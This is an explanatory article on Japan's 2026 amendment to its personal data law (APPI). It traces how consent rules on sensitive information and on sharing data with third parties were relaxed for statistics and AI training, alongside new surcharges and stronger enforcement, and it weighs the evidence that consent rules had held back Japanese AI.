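# Japan's 2026 revision of its personal data law to support AI development

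## Japan's personal data law before the reform

The Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI) is Japan's general privacy law. The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed it in 2003 and amended it heavily in 2026, in large part to make personal data easier to use for statistics and for developing artificial intelligence. The amendment grew out of a plan published on 9 January 2026 by the Personal Information Protection Commission, the independent body that enforces the APPI. The cabinet sent a bill to the Diet on 7 April, the Diet passed it on 10 July, and the government promulgated it on 17 July as Act No. 56 of 2026. Most of it is not yet in force. Heavier criminal penalties start on 17 January 2027, and the main body of the reform starts on a date that the cabinet will choose, no later than 17 July 2028 (A&O Shearman, *Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information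 promulgated*, 2026). As of December 2026, the commission is still drafting the detailed rules, and businesses still work under the old ones.

### Use without consent

The APPI generally lets a business collect and use ordinary personal information without asking the person, but the business must state its purpose. Under the official English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2003), a business must specify the purpose "as much as possible" (Article 17), notify the person of it or publish it (Article 21), and stay within it (Article 18). If the business collects the information directly from the person on a form or in a contract, it must state the purpose beforehand. A shop may therefore use purchase records to manage stock without its customers' consent if its published policy states that purpose. By contrast, the European Union's General Data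 Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal ground for every use of personal data, and consent is one of several such grounds.

The commission's secretariat explained the reasoning behind Japan's approach in a briefing for government, *個人情報等の取扱いに関係する政策の企画立案・実施の考え方について* (2025). The rules for private business rely on each company to govern itself and on the people whose data it holds to monitor it. The company tells these people its purpose when it collects their data and asks for their consent before passing the data on. They can demand to see the data, correct it or stop its use. The law therefore requires consent at particular points, and two of them caused most of the trouble for AI developers.

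### Kinds of information

The rules depend on the kind of information. *Personal information* is information about a living individual that identifies them by name, date of birth or some other detail. It includes information that doesn't identify anyone by itself but that the holder can easily match with other information that does. It also includes certain codes, such as those a computer derives from a person's physical features.

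*Personal data* is personal information in a database that someone can search for particular people. The details on a loose business card are personal information, and once a clerk types them into a customer database, the entry is personal data. The restrictions on passing information to others cover only personal data, but the restriction on acquiring sensitive information applies even if the information never enters a database.

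*Sensitive personal information* covers race, creed, social status, medical history, criminal record, having been the victim of a crime, and other items listed by cabinet order. All of these carry a risk of discrimination or prejudice. The Japanese term literally means "special care-required personal information". Legal 500's *Japan*, a lawyers' guide to the 2026 bill, notes that the category does not include facial recognition data.

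*Personally referable information* concerns an individual but does not identify anyone to the company that holds it. The usual example is the identifier in a browser cookie. A company can mostly use such information freely. Before passing it to another company that is likely to connect it with a known person, however, the company must confirm that the person has consented to the connection (Article 31).

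The APPI also has two categories for data that a company has deliberately stripped of identifying details:

- *Pseudonymised information* identifies nobody unless someone matches it with other information. A company may put it to new purposes and need not answer requests for access to it. It may not try to re-identify people or use the data to contact them, and it generally may not give the data to a third party.
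- *Anonymised information* must be impossible to trace to a person or to restore. A company may give it to others without consent, provided that it publishes the categories of information in the data and tells the recipient that the data is anonymised. Recipients may not try to re-identify anyone.

### Where the law requires consent

A business needs a person's consent before acquiring their sensitive personal information (Article 20(2)), with some exceptions. It does not need consent if another law provides for the acquisition, or if a public body needs help with its legal duties and asking for consent would interfere. It can also acquire the information without consent to protect life, health or property, or to promote public health or child development, but only if consent is difficult to obtain. Universities and other research institutions can do so for academic research, as long as this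 does not unjustly infringe people's rights.

Another exception allows a business to collect sensitive information without consent if it has already been published by the person concerned, a public body, a research institution, a news organisation, a professional writer, or a religious or political organisation acting as such. The commission can add to this list, which does not include an ordinary member of the public who writes about somebody else's illness.

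An organisation also needs a person's consent before giving their personal data to another organisation, which is called third-party provision (Article 27(1)). The exceptions are similar, but the conditions for some kinds of academic sharing are narrower. A&O Shearman note that the APPI has no equivalent for such sharing of the GDPR's "legitimate interests" ground, which sometimes lets a European company share data without consent because its reasons outweigh the effect on the individual.

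The APPI also allows businesses to share personal data without consent in some other cases. Under an opt-out procedure, a business may pass on data if it notifies people or makes the details readily available to them, files a notice with the commission, and stops sharing a person's data when they object. Sensitive information cannot be shared this way. Few businesses use the procedure; 266 did in March 2026, according to *個人情報保護委員会「令和７年度年次報告」のご報告* (渡邉 and 越田, 2026), a digest of the commission's annual report by two lawyers. The law also does not treat certain recipients as third parties: a contractor that handles the data on the business's behalf, a company that takes over the business, and the members of a defined group that has announced in advance which data they will share and why.

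A business also needs consent to use personal data beyond the stated purpose (Article 18). It can change the purpose without consent only if the new one is appreciably linked to the old. To send personal data to a third party abroad, a business generally needs the person's consent to the foreign transfer itself, after telling them about the other country's privacy protections (Article 28). This specific consent is not needed if the commission has recognised the country's protections as equivalent to Japan's, or if the recipient has a system for meeting equivalent standards.

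### A web crawl and a shared database

Suppose a developer crawls the web for text to train a language model and finds a forum post describing a named colleague's depression and a blog listing local people with convictions. Both contain sensitive personal information, and the exception for public information does not cover them, because the people described in them did not write them and neither did a newspaper or public body. Collecting the forum post would have been lawful if the colleague had written it. A crawler cannot reliably tell who wrote a page, and the developer has no practical way to find everyone mentioned and ask for their consent.

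Katsuya Uga, an emeritus professor of administrative and information law at the University of Tokyo, said in BUSINESS LAWYERS's interview *宇賀克也教授に聞く令和8年個人情報保護法改正* (2026) that sensitive information is hard to keep out of a crawl and that individual consent is unrealistic. As a result, he said, the more conscientious a company is, the more it hesitates. Legal 500 was more cautious about the legal risk, saying only that such collection "may" raise a concern. Either way, careful developers were at a disadvantage against those that crawled first and dealt with complaints later.

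Three retail chains might want to pool their customer records to train one model to forecast demand. Each chain can analyse its own records for a purpose it has stated. But if they put the records into a common database, each chain is giving personal data to the other two and needs consent from every customer, though some will refuse and many more will never reply.

The chains have other options, but each has a drawback. They could hire an AI company as a contractor, but a contractor may handle the data only as far as the client's own purpose requires. Legal 500 identified as an open question whether an AI provider acts on the client's behalf or is a third party receiving the client's data. The chains could also announce themselves as a group of joint users, but they must settle the members, the data and the purpose beforehand, which is awkward for records they collected years ago for something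 else. Pseudonymised data can move within such a group, but not to an outside developer that wants it for its own product. Anonymised data can go to anyone, but making the anonymisation irreversible may remove the detail that made pooling worthwhile, such as what is needed to recognise the same shopper in two chains' records.

The old law made joint AI projects slow and legally uncertain, though it did not forbid them. Uga called the need for consent to share personal data with third parties a shackle on AI developers. The exemption in the 2026 amendment addresses both the crawl and the shared database.

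### The commission and its powers

The commission has been in charge of the APPI since January 2016. It belongs to the Cabinet Office but exercises its powers independently. The prime minister appoints a chair and eight other members for five-year terms, with the consent of both houses of the Diet, and can remove them only on narrow grounds such as bankruptcy, a prison sentence or misconduct. By law, the commission must protect individuals' rights while giving due weight to the usefulness of personal information, including its contribution to new industries, so proposing to relax consent requirements for AI was within its mandate.

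The commission also supplies much of the law's detail. Cabinet orders rank directly below the APPI, followed by the commission's binding rules and then its guidelines and published answers to questions. Provisions that look settled in the statute can depend heavily on these lower layers.

The commission has a small staff for this work. Its annual report to the Diet, *令和７年度年次報告*, lists 237 posts at the end of March 2026 and a budget of about 4.07 billion yen for the fiscal year ending that month. The same staff also oversees ministries, local governments and the handling of Japan's national identity numbers. According to Jiji Press' *Japan Logs over 19,000 Personal Data Breaches in FY 2025*, companies and public bodies reported 19,417 data breaches in the same fiscal year, which is roughly 80 per post.

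When the commission suspects a violation it can demand documents and inspect premises. What it can do next is a ladder of measures:

1. It gives guidance or advice, which is not binding.
2. If a business has broken certain provisions and individuals need protection, the commission formally recommends that the business stop or put things right.
3. If the business ignores the recommendation without good reason, and serious harm to individuals' rights is imminent, the commission can order it to comply.
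4. Disobeying an order is a crime. An offender faces up to one year in prison or a fine of up to 1 million yen, and a company a fine of up to 100 million yen.

The commission can issue an emergency order without first making a recommendation, but under the old law it could do so only where serious harm was already occurring and the matter was urgent. It cannot impose financial penalties itself. Fines require prosecution in the criminal courts and, with few exceptions, are possible only after a business has defied an order. The main exception is that a business, or a current or former officer or employee, commits a crime even without defying an order if they supply or misappropriate, for illicit profit, a personal information database they handled in the course of business. Outside these exceptions, a company that sold data unlawfully could keep the proceeds if it stopped as soon as the commission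 ordered it to.

The commission has rarely used its stronger enforcement powers. According to 渡邉 and 越田's digest, it issued businesses 455 instances of guidance or advice, two recommendations and one order in the fiscal year to March 2026, compared with 395 instances of guidance or advice, one recommendation and no orders the year before. The order, issued in May 2025 against the name-list broker Business Planning, was the first emergency order under the APPI. The broker had supplied people's details despite knowing that the buyers might be acting illegally, which exposed those people to approaches from fraud gangs. A second broker received a recommendation in September 2025 for similar conduct.

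An earlier case shows how enforcement can escalate from a recommendation to a criminal complaint. A website was publishing the names and addresses of people who had gone bankrupt. The commission recommended on 20 July 2022 that the operator stop, but the operator refused, as reported in MLex's *Bankruptcy website ordered to suspend operation by Japan's privacy commission* (2022). The commission issued an order on 2 November. On 11 January 2023 it announced, in *破産者等の個人情報を違法に取り扱っている事業者に対する個人情報の保護に関する法律に基づく対応について* (2023), that it had filed a criminal complaint with the investigating authorities. This was nearly six months after the recommendation, and each day the information stayed online did further damage.

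The small number of orders does not necessarily mean that enforcement is weak, since many companies presumably comply once they receive guidance. The APPI expressly provides for naming a business only when it defies an order, but 渡邉 and 越田 observe that the commission often names those that receive recommendations, and sometimes those that receive only guidance, which gives companies a reason to comply. Uga nevertheless blamed the law itself, arguing that the conditions for an order were too strict and that the criminal penalties hardly worked because police and prosecutors are busy with ordinary crime. This criticism applies better to name-list brokers and anonymous website operators than to large companies, since publicity is unlikely to sway businesses with little reputation to lose. The 2026 amendment lowers the threshold for orders and adds the commission's first financial penalties.

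### The three-year review

The reform was prompted by a supplementary provision, Article 10, that the Diet included when it amended the APPI in 2020. It requires the government to review how the law is working every three years after the amendment takes effect. The review must consider international trends in data protection, advances in information technology, and the growth of new industries that use personal information. If the government finds it necessary, it must take measures based on the results. The provision does not guarantee a new law, and the factors it lists can support looser rules as easily as stricter ones.

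The 2020 revision took full effect on 1 April 2022, which made the first review due in 2025. According to the commission's *「個人情報保護法 いわゆる３年ごと見直しに係る検討」の今後の検討の進め方について* (2025), it started the review early, in November 2023. ChatGPT had been available for a year by then.

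## 2023 to 2025, from a warning to OpenAI to a proposed exemption

Before the review began, the commission applied the consent rule to a language model. On 1 June 2023 it sent a warning to OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, and the next day it published a summary in *生成 AI サービスの利用に関する注意喚起等について* (2023). It acted under Article 147 of the APPI, which lets it give non-binding guidance and advice. A law firm newsletter, Policy Research Institute's *The first administrative guidance to generative AI platform* (2023), called the warning the first such guidance to a generative AI platform.

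The commission told OpenAI not to acquire sensitive personal information without prior consent, whether about ChatGPT's users or anyone else, unless one of the exceptions in the APPI applied. For data collected for machine learning, it asked for four steps:

1. Take measures to keep sensitive information out of the data being collected.
2. As soon as possible after collection, reduce whatever sensitive information the data may contain as far as possible.
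3. If sensitive information still turns up, delete it or make the people concerned unidentifiable, and do so before turning the data into a training set.
4. If the person concerned or a body such as the commission asks OpenAI not to collect sensitive information from a particular site or third party, comply unless there is a legitimate reason to refuse.

OpenAI was also told not to handle sensitive information that users typed into prompts after opting out of machine learning, and to state its purposes for using personal information in Japanese to both users and non-users.

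This was a mild response for the time. Italy's data protection authority had temporarily halted a generative AI service over possible breaches of the GDPR, according to a joint statement on generative AI by the G7 countries' privacy regulators. Japan's commission said it was weighing individuals' rights against the public benefits of new technology, such as higher productivity and progress on climate change.

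### What the warning left open

The APPI forbids *acquiring* sensitive information without consent, so on a strict reading a developer breaks the law as soon as its crawler saves the forum post about a colleague's depression, even if it deletes the post a week later. Yet the second and third steps apply only if the developer has already collected some sensitive information. The commission did not say whether a developer that followed all four steps had complied with the law or had broken it in a way the commission would tolerate.

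Other developers had further reasons for doubt, because the warning was addressed only to OpenAI and set no standard for how much filtering was enough, and the commission reserved the right to add to it. One contributor to the later review pointed out that proving a training set is free of sensitive information is extremely difficult, because nobody can realistically inspect a large dataset in full. This contributor argued that the rules should assume such information is present.

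In 2023 the commission told OpenAI not to collect sensitive information without consent, but less than two years later it proposed letting developers collect it from public sources without consent. In a 2026 newsletter on the bill, the lawyer 渡邉 describes the eventual exemption as a continuation of the warning, since the commission has consistently wanted sensitive information removed or de-identified before training. That is a fair account of the safeguards, but it doesn't reflect the change on consent.

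### The interim report and the response

The commission opened its review in November 2023, heard from industry associations and academics, and published an interim report on 27 June 2024. The report covered children's data, facial recognition and penalties, among other subjects. The commission's reasoning on AI started from public benefit, which is also the basis of the APPI's existing exceptions. According to IAPP's *Japan's DPA publishes interim summary of amendments to data protection regulations*, it regarded generative AI as one of the technologies that could become fundamental to daily life but did not fit easily within those exceptions. It would therefore consider new exceptions to the consent requirement, depending on how much society needed a technology and how far it served the public interest.

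This test would have been awkward to apply because someone would have had to decide which AI systems served the public interest. A commercial chatbot or a shop's demand-forecasting system might not have qualified.

The commission took comments until 29 July and received 2,448 from 1,731 commenters, only 72 of them organisations or businesses. According to the commission's paper of 22 January 2025, 1,486 comments (about 61 per cent) concerned generative AI, 150 children's data, 120 biometric data and 52 surcharges. This breakdown is by subject and does not show how many commenters supported or opposed an exemption for AI. Surcharges became the hardest issue to settle despite drawing few comments, which shows that the public and the lobbyists had different priorities.

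A surcharge is a payment the commission could order from a company that had profited from breaking the law. The interim report also raised two kinds of collective lawsuit, in which a consumer organisation would sue either to stop an unlawful use of data or to recover money for people harmed by, for example, a data leak. Kuroda, Uehara and Sasaki (2025) explain that the commission thought the surcharge and the lawsuits would heavily affect businesses and individuals and needed more consensus, so it gave them to a separate expert group. The group had seven members, according to Mondaq (2025), and met seven times between July and December 2024.

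### Business groups against consumer groups

Business groups wanted the review to slow down. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business federation, told the commission in July 2024 that reviewing the law every three years did not have to mean changing it each time. It said the commission should study current practice and the likely effects before tightening any rules. JEITA, the electronics industry association, complained that the most conscientious companies read new rules most strictly and so bear the heaviest burden. It said this had happened with an earlier duty to keep records of data shared with third parties. JEITA wanted any stricter rule to be narrow, with its purpose set out in writing.

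The commission's compilation of opinions from eight experts and 22 organisations, which covers the period to April 2025, gives the fullest account of the arguments over penalties. The contributors include Keidanren (Japan's largest business federation), consumer groups, the Japan Medical Association and the national bar federation. The commission did not identify who gave each opinion, although the interests behind many are clear.

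Opponents of surcharges said that Japan had not yet built a system for using data, and that penalties would scare companies away from using it before one existed. They also said that nobody had identified cases that existing powers could not deter, and that if the worry was name-list brokers supplying criminals, the law could target brokers. On collective lawsuits, they argued that outsiders can recognise a misleading advertisement or an unfair contract term but usually cannot tell whether a company is handling data unlawfully, so consumer organisations might send demands to companies that had done nothing wrong.

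Supporters replied that ordinary fines were too small to matter. One cited a case under a consumer protection law in which an offender paid a 3 million yen fine and kept several billion yen in unlawful gains. Another doubted that penalties discourage data use, since the United States has civil penalties and uses data more than any other country. Almost none of the people affected by a leak will find it worthwhile to sue alone, because leaks typically affect a great many people but harm each of them only slightly.

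The opponents had a point about evidence. The commission had seldom used its stronger powers, partly because the conditions for orders were strict, so it had seldom seen them fail. The American comparison shows that penalties and heavy data use can coexist, but it does not show that surcharges would have no effect on cautious Japanese companies.

The expert group did not resolve the dispute. Its report of 25 December 2024 set out both positions, according to one of the opinions in the compilation. The report also outlined a surcharge limited to four kinds of violation and to large cases that had harmed people's rights. The final design largely kept these limits.

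By then the timetable was slipping. Business groups had asked the commission to return to the law's basic purpose before discussing particular changes, and in October 2024 it agreed to a new round of hearings. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) reported that it was unclear whether a bill would reach the Diet session of January to June 2025, and none did. In *個人情報保護法の制度的課題と令和 7 年改正に向けた考察*, Fumio Shimpo, a law professor at Keio University who took part in the hearings, describes a winding path to reform and counts business opposition to surcharges among the causes. Since the commission was preparing a single amendment, the dispute over penalties probably also delayed the looser consent rules that many of the same companies wanted.

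### A new reason to drop consent

The hearings produced the argument on which the exemption now rests. In November and December 2024 the commission's secretariat heard 11 experts and 17 organisations, four of them consumer groups. Its summary of the hearings distinguishes two views of why the law involves people in decisions about their data:

- On one view, which underlies the APPI's existing rules, asking people is a way of keeping companies in line.
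- On the other, people have a right to decide what happens to information about them, whether or not a company is likely to misuse it.

The two views of consent have different implications for statistical uses of personal data. Participants who saw consent as a check on companies agreed that it was not essential when the use had no direct effect on the person. If consent is a right, however, the harmlessness of a use is not enough to justify going without it. Some participants accepted that social need and the burden of asking could limit the right, while others insisted that the person should in principle be involved.

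Most of those who spoke about generative AI thought that training did not require consent. They reasoned that training turns data into parameters, the numbers that make up a model, which they took to contain no personal information. An AI specialist added that removing every trace of one person from the training data is extremely hard and that leaving one person out hardly changes the model, so controlling what the model produces was more realistic. Others still wanted a say over the use of their own information for training.

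The commission had prompted this line of thought by asking, in its paper for the hearings, whether the law needed to involve people at all when a company wanted only general results, such as statistics. The answers supported an idea it was already considering.

On 22 January 2025 the commission announced that it would consider whether a use directly affected the person whose data was used, as well as the use's public benefit. Under this test, a commercial model could qualify on the same terms as a public health study, without anyone having to judge whether a chatbot was good for society.

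The proposal followed on 5 February, in *個人情報保護法の制度的課題に対する考え方について* (2025). The commission suggested dropping the consent requirement for giving personal data to a third party and for acquiring sensitive information that is already public, provided that the data was used only to create statistics or similar results. These results had to be general, with any link to particular people removed. A note added that the results could come from AI development "that can be classed as" statistics creation.

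The commission gave two reasons. Businesses increasingly needed to combine their data and analyse it together, and results that no longer corresponded to particular people posed little risk to anyone's rights. It also proposed conditions:

- The companies would publish their names and describe the statistics they meant to create.
- The provider and the recipient would agree in writing that the data was for this purpose only.
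- The recipient, or the company collecting public information, would not use the data for anything else or pass it on.

The three retail chains could thus have pooled their customer records to train a forecasting model, and the crawler's operator could have kept the forum post in its training data.

On 5 March the commission published a fuller version covering the whole reform, and its slides of 24 April 2025 reproduce the text. Some significant changes were in the notes. A recipient could now acquire sensitive information through a transfer without consent, so the exemption was not limited to sensitive information already in public view and could cover a hospital's records. A company could also collect public sensitive information to hand it to another company for statistics. In February the commission had promised to settle the details while listening carefully to stakeholders, but the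 March text referred instead to rules that would let the system run smoothly, in line with the purpose of the amendment.

### How far the reasoning held

The commission's case was strong for ordinary statistics. If the three chains produce a table of average spending by age and district, with enough people in every cell, the table poses little risk to any customer. Asking for consent would not protect customers much either. Participants in the hearings broadly agreed that people cannot follow what every company does with their data and have little power to change it. Customers therefore lose little if consent that they give without reading is replaced by something more effective.

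But that argument concerned only the finished statistics. To produce them, the chains would first have to exchange names and purchase records, which could leak or which a recipient could use to send advertisements. The commission's conditions forbade other uses, but this would do little to stop a company that never intended to obey. Contributors proposed outside certification of recipients, a duty to delete the data once the statistics were complete, and a right for individuals to opt out. According to one expert opinion, surcharges and collective lawsuits should be introduced together with the exemption, because nobody can verify in advance that a recipient will keep its word, so the law has to make breaking it expensive.

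In March 2025, the commission had a definite proposal for relaxing consent requirements but said only that surcharges and collective lawsuits needed continued discussion. It later adopted surcharges but left out collective lawsuits.

Medical data was an even harder case. One critic, writing from the standpoint of medical care, objected that doctors handle records strictly even when treating the patient, while the proposal would let companies with little understanding of privacy or security receive named records. The critic asked who would check that the results no longer corresponded to individuals and who would answer for a mistake. The February and March papers named no one to do this checking and left the companies to assess their own projects, subject to publication and possible later investigation by the commission.

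The argument also fits AI models less well than tables. A table of averages shows everything it contains, but a model's parameters cannot be read this way, and a model may reproduce parts of its training data. Contributors who favoured the exemption raised this problem themselves. One noted that completely removing personal information from a model is said to be difficult, and feared that if even a trace disqualified a project, developers would have to anonymise their data first and end up with worse models. This contributor proposed allowing the training as long as the developer took steps to stop the model from outputting personal information. Another worried that a chatbot might answer questions with details of someone's private life.

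The proposed phrase about AI that could be "classed as" statistics creation made the lawfulness of training depend on a classification that the commission had yet to define. Business contributors wanted generative AI to count as statistics by default, with any exceptions spelled out. Others asked whether the phrase covered learning from users' conversations or fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model for a particular task. One gave the example of a company connecting a model to customer records so that it can look people up when answering a question. This should clearly fall outside the phrase, because it is a searchable customer database even if the company describes the project as AI development. Researchers have since studied in detail whether a trained model itself still holds personal data, which is partly an empirical question.

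Other contributors accepted the commission's test, that people should be involved when a use of their data directly affects them, but argued that the law should then become stricter for such uses. The obvious candidate was profiling, the use of data to predict someone's characteristics or behaviour and treat them accordingly. For example, a bank might train a model on pooled records under the exemption without directly affecting anyone, but it would directly affect loan applicants if it then used the model to decide who gets a loan. The commission had itself named the spread of profiling as a reason for updating the law, yet it put off new rules on profiling to a later discussion. It therefore applied its new principle mainly where doing so loosened the law, though this does not refute the case for the exemption.

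Companies thought parts of the proposal were too strict. Some feared that announcing a project in advance would reveal confidential plans or attract hostile press coverage, even if the risk to individuals was small. They wanted to describe their partners in general terms, or to rely on supervision of the recipient instead. These changes would have weakened the announcement requirement, which did more than any other condition to help outsiders notice a questionable project.

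### From privacy law to AI policy

While the commission argued with its stakeholders, the rest of the government began planning for wider use of data. In December 2024 it set up a panel on data in medicine, finance, industry and other fields. The panel's work led to cabinet decisions on 13 June 2025, which the commission quotes in an annex to the January 2026 plan. In its annual economic policy, the cabinet called for a virtuous circle between data and AI. It aimed to submit new legislation on data use to the next ordinary Diet session and described the amendment of the APPI as support for this programme. It set no deadline for the APPI bill, promising only to reach an early conclusion and submit it.

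The cabinet also dealt with the dispute that had held up the reform. In its regulatory reform plan, it told the commission to work out the rules on consent, including those for creating statistics, together with enforcement rules, as one balanced system. In its digital policy plan, it listed surcharges, orders and criminal penalties as options and asked for measures that would be effective without unduly discouraging business. The cabinet thus committed to stronger enforcement in the same bill as the exemption, as supporters of surcharges wanted, while assuring opponents that it would be restrained. It had not yet promised to introduce a surcharge.

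On 23 December 2025 the cabinet adopted the AI Basic Plan, which directed the commission to examine how consent rules could ease AI development that counts as statistics creation, and how to make companies comply. The cabinet also repeated its call for the early submission of a bill to amend the APPI. The commission published its plan for that bill 17 days later.

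## January to April 2026, the plan becomes a bill

The commission set out its policy in under four pages, with a two-page annex on contractors and surcharges. It included no statutory wording and said that it would keep negotiating with the parties concerned while it drafted the law. In the January 2026 plan it grouped the changes under four headings:

- *Promoting proper data use.* The exemption from consent for statistics creation, proposed in 2025, would go ahead. Consent would also be unnecessary where a use clearly did not go against the person's wishes. The exceptions for public health and for protecting life would become easier to use, and hospitals would count as research institutions.
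- *Rules matched to risk.* For children under 16, a parent or other legal representative would give consent. Companies would have to tell people how they handle facial feature data. Contractors would get revised duties, and companies would not always have to notify people of a breach that posed little risk to them.
- *Preventing misuse.* The ban on improper use and dishonest acquisition would extend to information that lets someone contact or influence a particular person without identifying them. Businesses that share data under the opt-out procedure would have to check who the recipient is and what it wants the data for.
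- *Making compliance effective.* The commission could issue orders more easily, criminal penalties would rise, and a company that profited from a serious violation would pay a surcharge equal to its gain.

The commission committed itself to a surcharge but dropped a version that would have penalised companies whose poor security led to a data leak. Its secretary-general told a government panel on data use on 27 January that the criteria were too vague and the thinking behind it was not mature enough, according to the minutes in デジタル行財政改革会議's *第16回データ利活用制度・システム検討会* (2026).

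Much of the exemption for statistics remained unwritten. The commission expected to limit it to cases that pose little risk to individuals' rights, which commission rules would later define. The commission still gave no test for which AI projects counted as creating statistics. Its rules would also set some of the terms a contract must include for a contractor that only follows instructions to be exempt from most of the APPI's duties.

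The secretary-general said that, to hold companies to the permitted purpose, the commission would rely first on their duty to announce their projects. The APPI would set only a minimum, and stricter rules for particular industries could come from other laws or self-regulation.

### How the press reported the plan

On the day of publication, Jiji Press's *Japan Eyes Easing Personal Info Rules to Facilitate AI Development* reported that developers would no longer need consent to train AI on certain kinds of personal information, including criminal and medical histories. It did not mention that the exemption covered only the creation of statistics, or that developers collecting sensitive information themselves could take only what was already public. Readers could easily have concluded that any company would be allowed to train any model on anyone's medical records.

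The exemption limits the purpose for which data can be used, but it does not exclude private medical records. The International Bar Association's *Japan's 2025–2026 reforms of health data, AI and clinical research*, an analysis of the later bill, notes that one organisation can give data to another under the exemption whether or not the data has been made public, and that the medical sector could use this widely.

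MLex's *Japan to amend data privacy law to facilitate AI training* (2026) reported that the consent requirements would be removed "in certain contexts". This was more accurate, but the article didn't explain the contexts, and it described the policy document as a finalised draft amendment. Whether "in limited cases" would be a fair summary depends on the kind of limit. The commission limited the purpose and promised further limits in its rules, but it didn't confine the exemption to particular industries or developers. It also set no ceiling on the amount of data, so a single project could involve the histories of a million patients. IAPP's *Japan's APPI amendment bill would open narrow lane for some AI uses* later used "in limited cases" to describe the exceptions to the ban on passing the data on again, not the exemption as a whole.

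### Why the commission dropped collective lawsuits

The commission kept the surcharge but left out both kinds of lawsuit by consumer organisations, for injunctions and for compensation.

In the plan, the commission said it still had to consider how well the parties were cooperating and how lawsuits designed for consumer disputes would fit a law that protects individuals in general. The secretary-general added on 27 January that the organisations entitled to bring such suits deal with consumer transactions, whereas the misuse of personal data can harm people who have bought nothing. The commission wanted first to build closer ties with these organisations and encourage them to take up people's complaints about personal data. It also promised to improve its telephone helpline.

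If a developer crawls a forum post in which someone describes a colleague's depression, the colleague is probably not the developer's customer, which creates a legal difficulty. In *個人情報保護法 いわゆる 3年ごと見直しの制度改正方針の公表*, the lawyers 河合 and 石川 (2026) called for more debate on how organisations could act for people who have no contract with the company concerned. Yet these people particularly need someone to sue on their behalf, since they may never learn that the developer has their information. The difficulty was a reason to design a new kind of lawsuit carefully, and the commission had been considering the matter since 2024.

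Katsuya Uga, the emeritus law professor, blamed business opposition. Companies had feared a flood of abusive suits, and in his interview with BUSINESS LAWYERS, held on 28 May while the bill was before the Diet, Uga answered with figures from comparable laws:

| Kind of lawsuit | Average number a year |
|---|---|
| Suits under the law on access to government information | Fewer than 20 |
| Suits by consumer organisations to stop unlawful business practices | About 5 |
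| Suits by consumer organisations to establish that a company owes money to a group of consumers | About 1 |

Uga said business groups had raised the same fear in 2015, when the Diet made it clear that individuals could go to court to enforce requests about their own data. The flood of lawsuits they feared did not follow. He also argued that the commission had too few staff to catch every violation, and that private enforcement was all the more necessary because the surcharge was so narrow.

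The figures are good evidence against the fear of a flood of lawsuits. They cover only cases that reached a court, so they do not address the review's other objection, that organisations might send mistaken demands to companies that had done nothing wrong. They also weaken Uga's argument about staffing. If consumer organisations bring roughly one compensation suit a year across all consumer business, they would probably have brought few over personal data, although the possibility of a suit might have made some companies more careful.

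### The cabinet approves a bill

The government had planned to submit the bill to the ordinary Diet session due to start on 23 January, but submitted it to a special session instead. In a talk on 18 February, the lawyer Yoichiro Itakura expected the bill to be submitted in about May and passed in June or July, according to JIPDEC's *個人情報保護法第二次3年ごと見直しとデータ利活用関係法制の現状* (2026). The cabinet approved it sooner, on 7 April, and sent it to the lower house the same day, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Fine Repeat Personal Info Rule Violators* (2026). That headline was misleading about the surcharge, since the January plan did not require repeated violations.

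In April 2026, only the cabinet had acted on the bill. Digital Policy Alert's *Cabinet approved Bill amending Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2026) records the step of 7 April as the submission of Bill No. 54. The upper house completed the enactment on 10 July, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development* (2026). Some websites wrongly date the enactment to April. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), for example, states that the Diet enacted the law on 14 April.

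On the same day, the cabinet approved a companion bill to amend an existing law on digital administration. In 2025 the cabinet had hoped for a new law on data use instead. Under the scheme officials described in January, a business that wants to use state data can ask the government to certify its project, and the commission checks during certification whether the project complies with the APPI. A company unsure whether its model counted as statistics creation could therefore find out before it started, but only if the project used state data.

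Hisashi Matsumoto, the digital minister, presented the APPI bill as industrial policy. Digital Watch's *Japan approves APPI amendment bill on personal data, AI training, and fines* reports that he called the use of sensitive data without consent important for developing domestic AI models, and said the bill balanced this aim with surcharges and stronger protection for children's and facial data. On 20 April he told the cabinet's council on digital reform that the two bills would help make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI, according to the minutes of デジタル行財政改革会議 (2026). By June he had gone further, warning that Japan could become an "AI colony" if it did not keep pushing AI development, according to Digital Today's *Japan digital minister warns of AI colony*.

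### Were consent rules holding Japanese AI back?

Matsumoto's case assumes that consent rules had stopped or delayed projects. Most of the evidence concerned companies' doubts about the law. Legal 500's *Proposed Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information* identified these doubts as a likely reason for the bill. Neither the secretary-general on 27 January nor Matsumoto on 20 April said how many projects the consent rules had stopped or delayed.

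The drug industry offered the most concrete example. Its representative told the data-use panel in January that the health ministry and a state medical research agency hold data that patients have agreed to let others reuse, but that in quite a few cases companies avoid using it because it is unclear whether the patients agreed to commercial use. The representative hoped that the exemption and the certification scheme together would solve this. The consent rules were plainly an obstacle to drug research using existing medical data, but that is quite different from building a Japanese rival to ChatGPT.

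Other remarks at the same meeting suggest that demand was weaker than the political case implied:

- A lawyer on the panel recalled how hard the government had found it to uncover any need for data sharing.
- A consumer advisers' representative noted that officials had presented only three examples of possible projects, fewer than the panel had first imagined. People used to blame the APPI for holding back data use, she said, and it would be awkward if the obstacle went and no projects appeared.
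- Keidanren's representative regretted the loss of the separate data law but accepted that there was not enough evidence of need to justify one.

All three were discussing the companion scheme, so their remarks are only indirect evidence about the APPI exemption. The effects of legal barriers can also be hard to see, because companies seldom develop projects they expect their lawyers to reject. Even so, if many companies had projects waiting for a change in the law, one might expect the panel to have found more examples after more than a year of meetings.

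Lack of money is a more obvious explanation for Japan's gap with the leading countries than its consent rules, and changing those rules would not pay for computing power. Digital Today puts domestic investment in AI research from 2019 to 2023 at about $329 billion in the United States, $133 billion in China and $10 billion in Japan. When the economy ministry proposed spending public money on a Japanese version of ChatGPT, some members of the ruling party called the idea reckless because Japan lacked the resources to compete, and the ministry abandoned the goal.

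Japan's experience with copyright also counts against a purely legal explanation. According to the International Bar Association, commentators sometimes compare the new exemption to Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, an existing exception that helps AI developers use protected works. Japan trailed even with this permissive rule for training data, though it might have trailed further without it.

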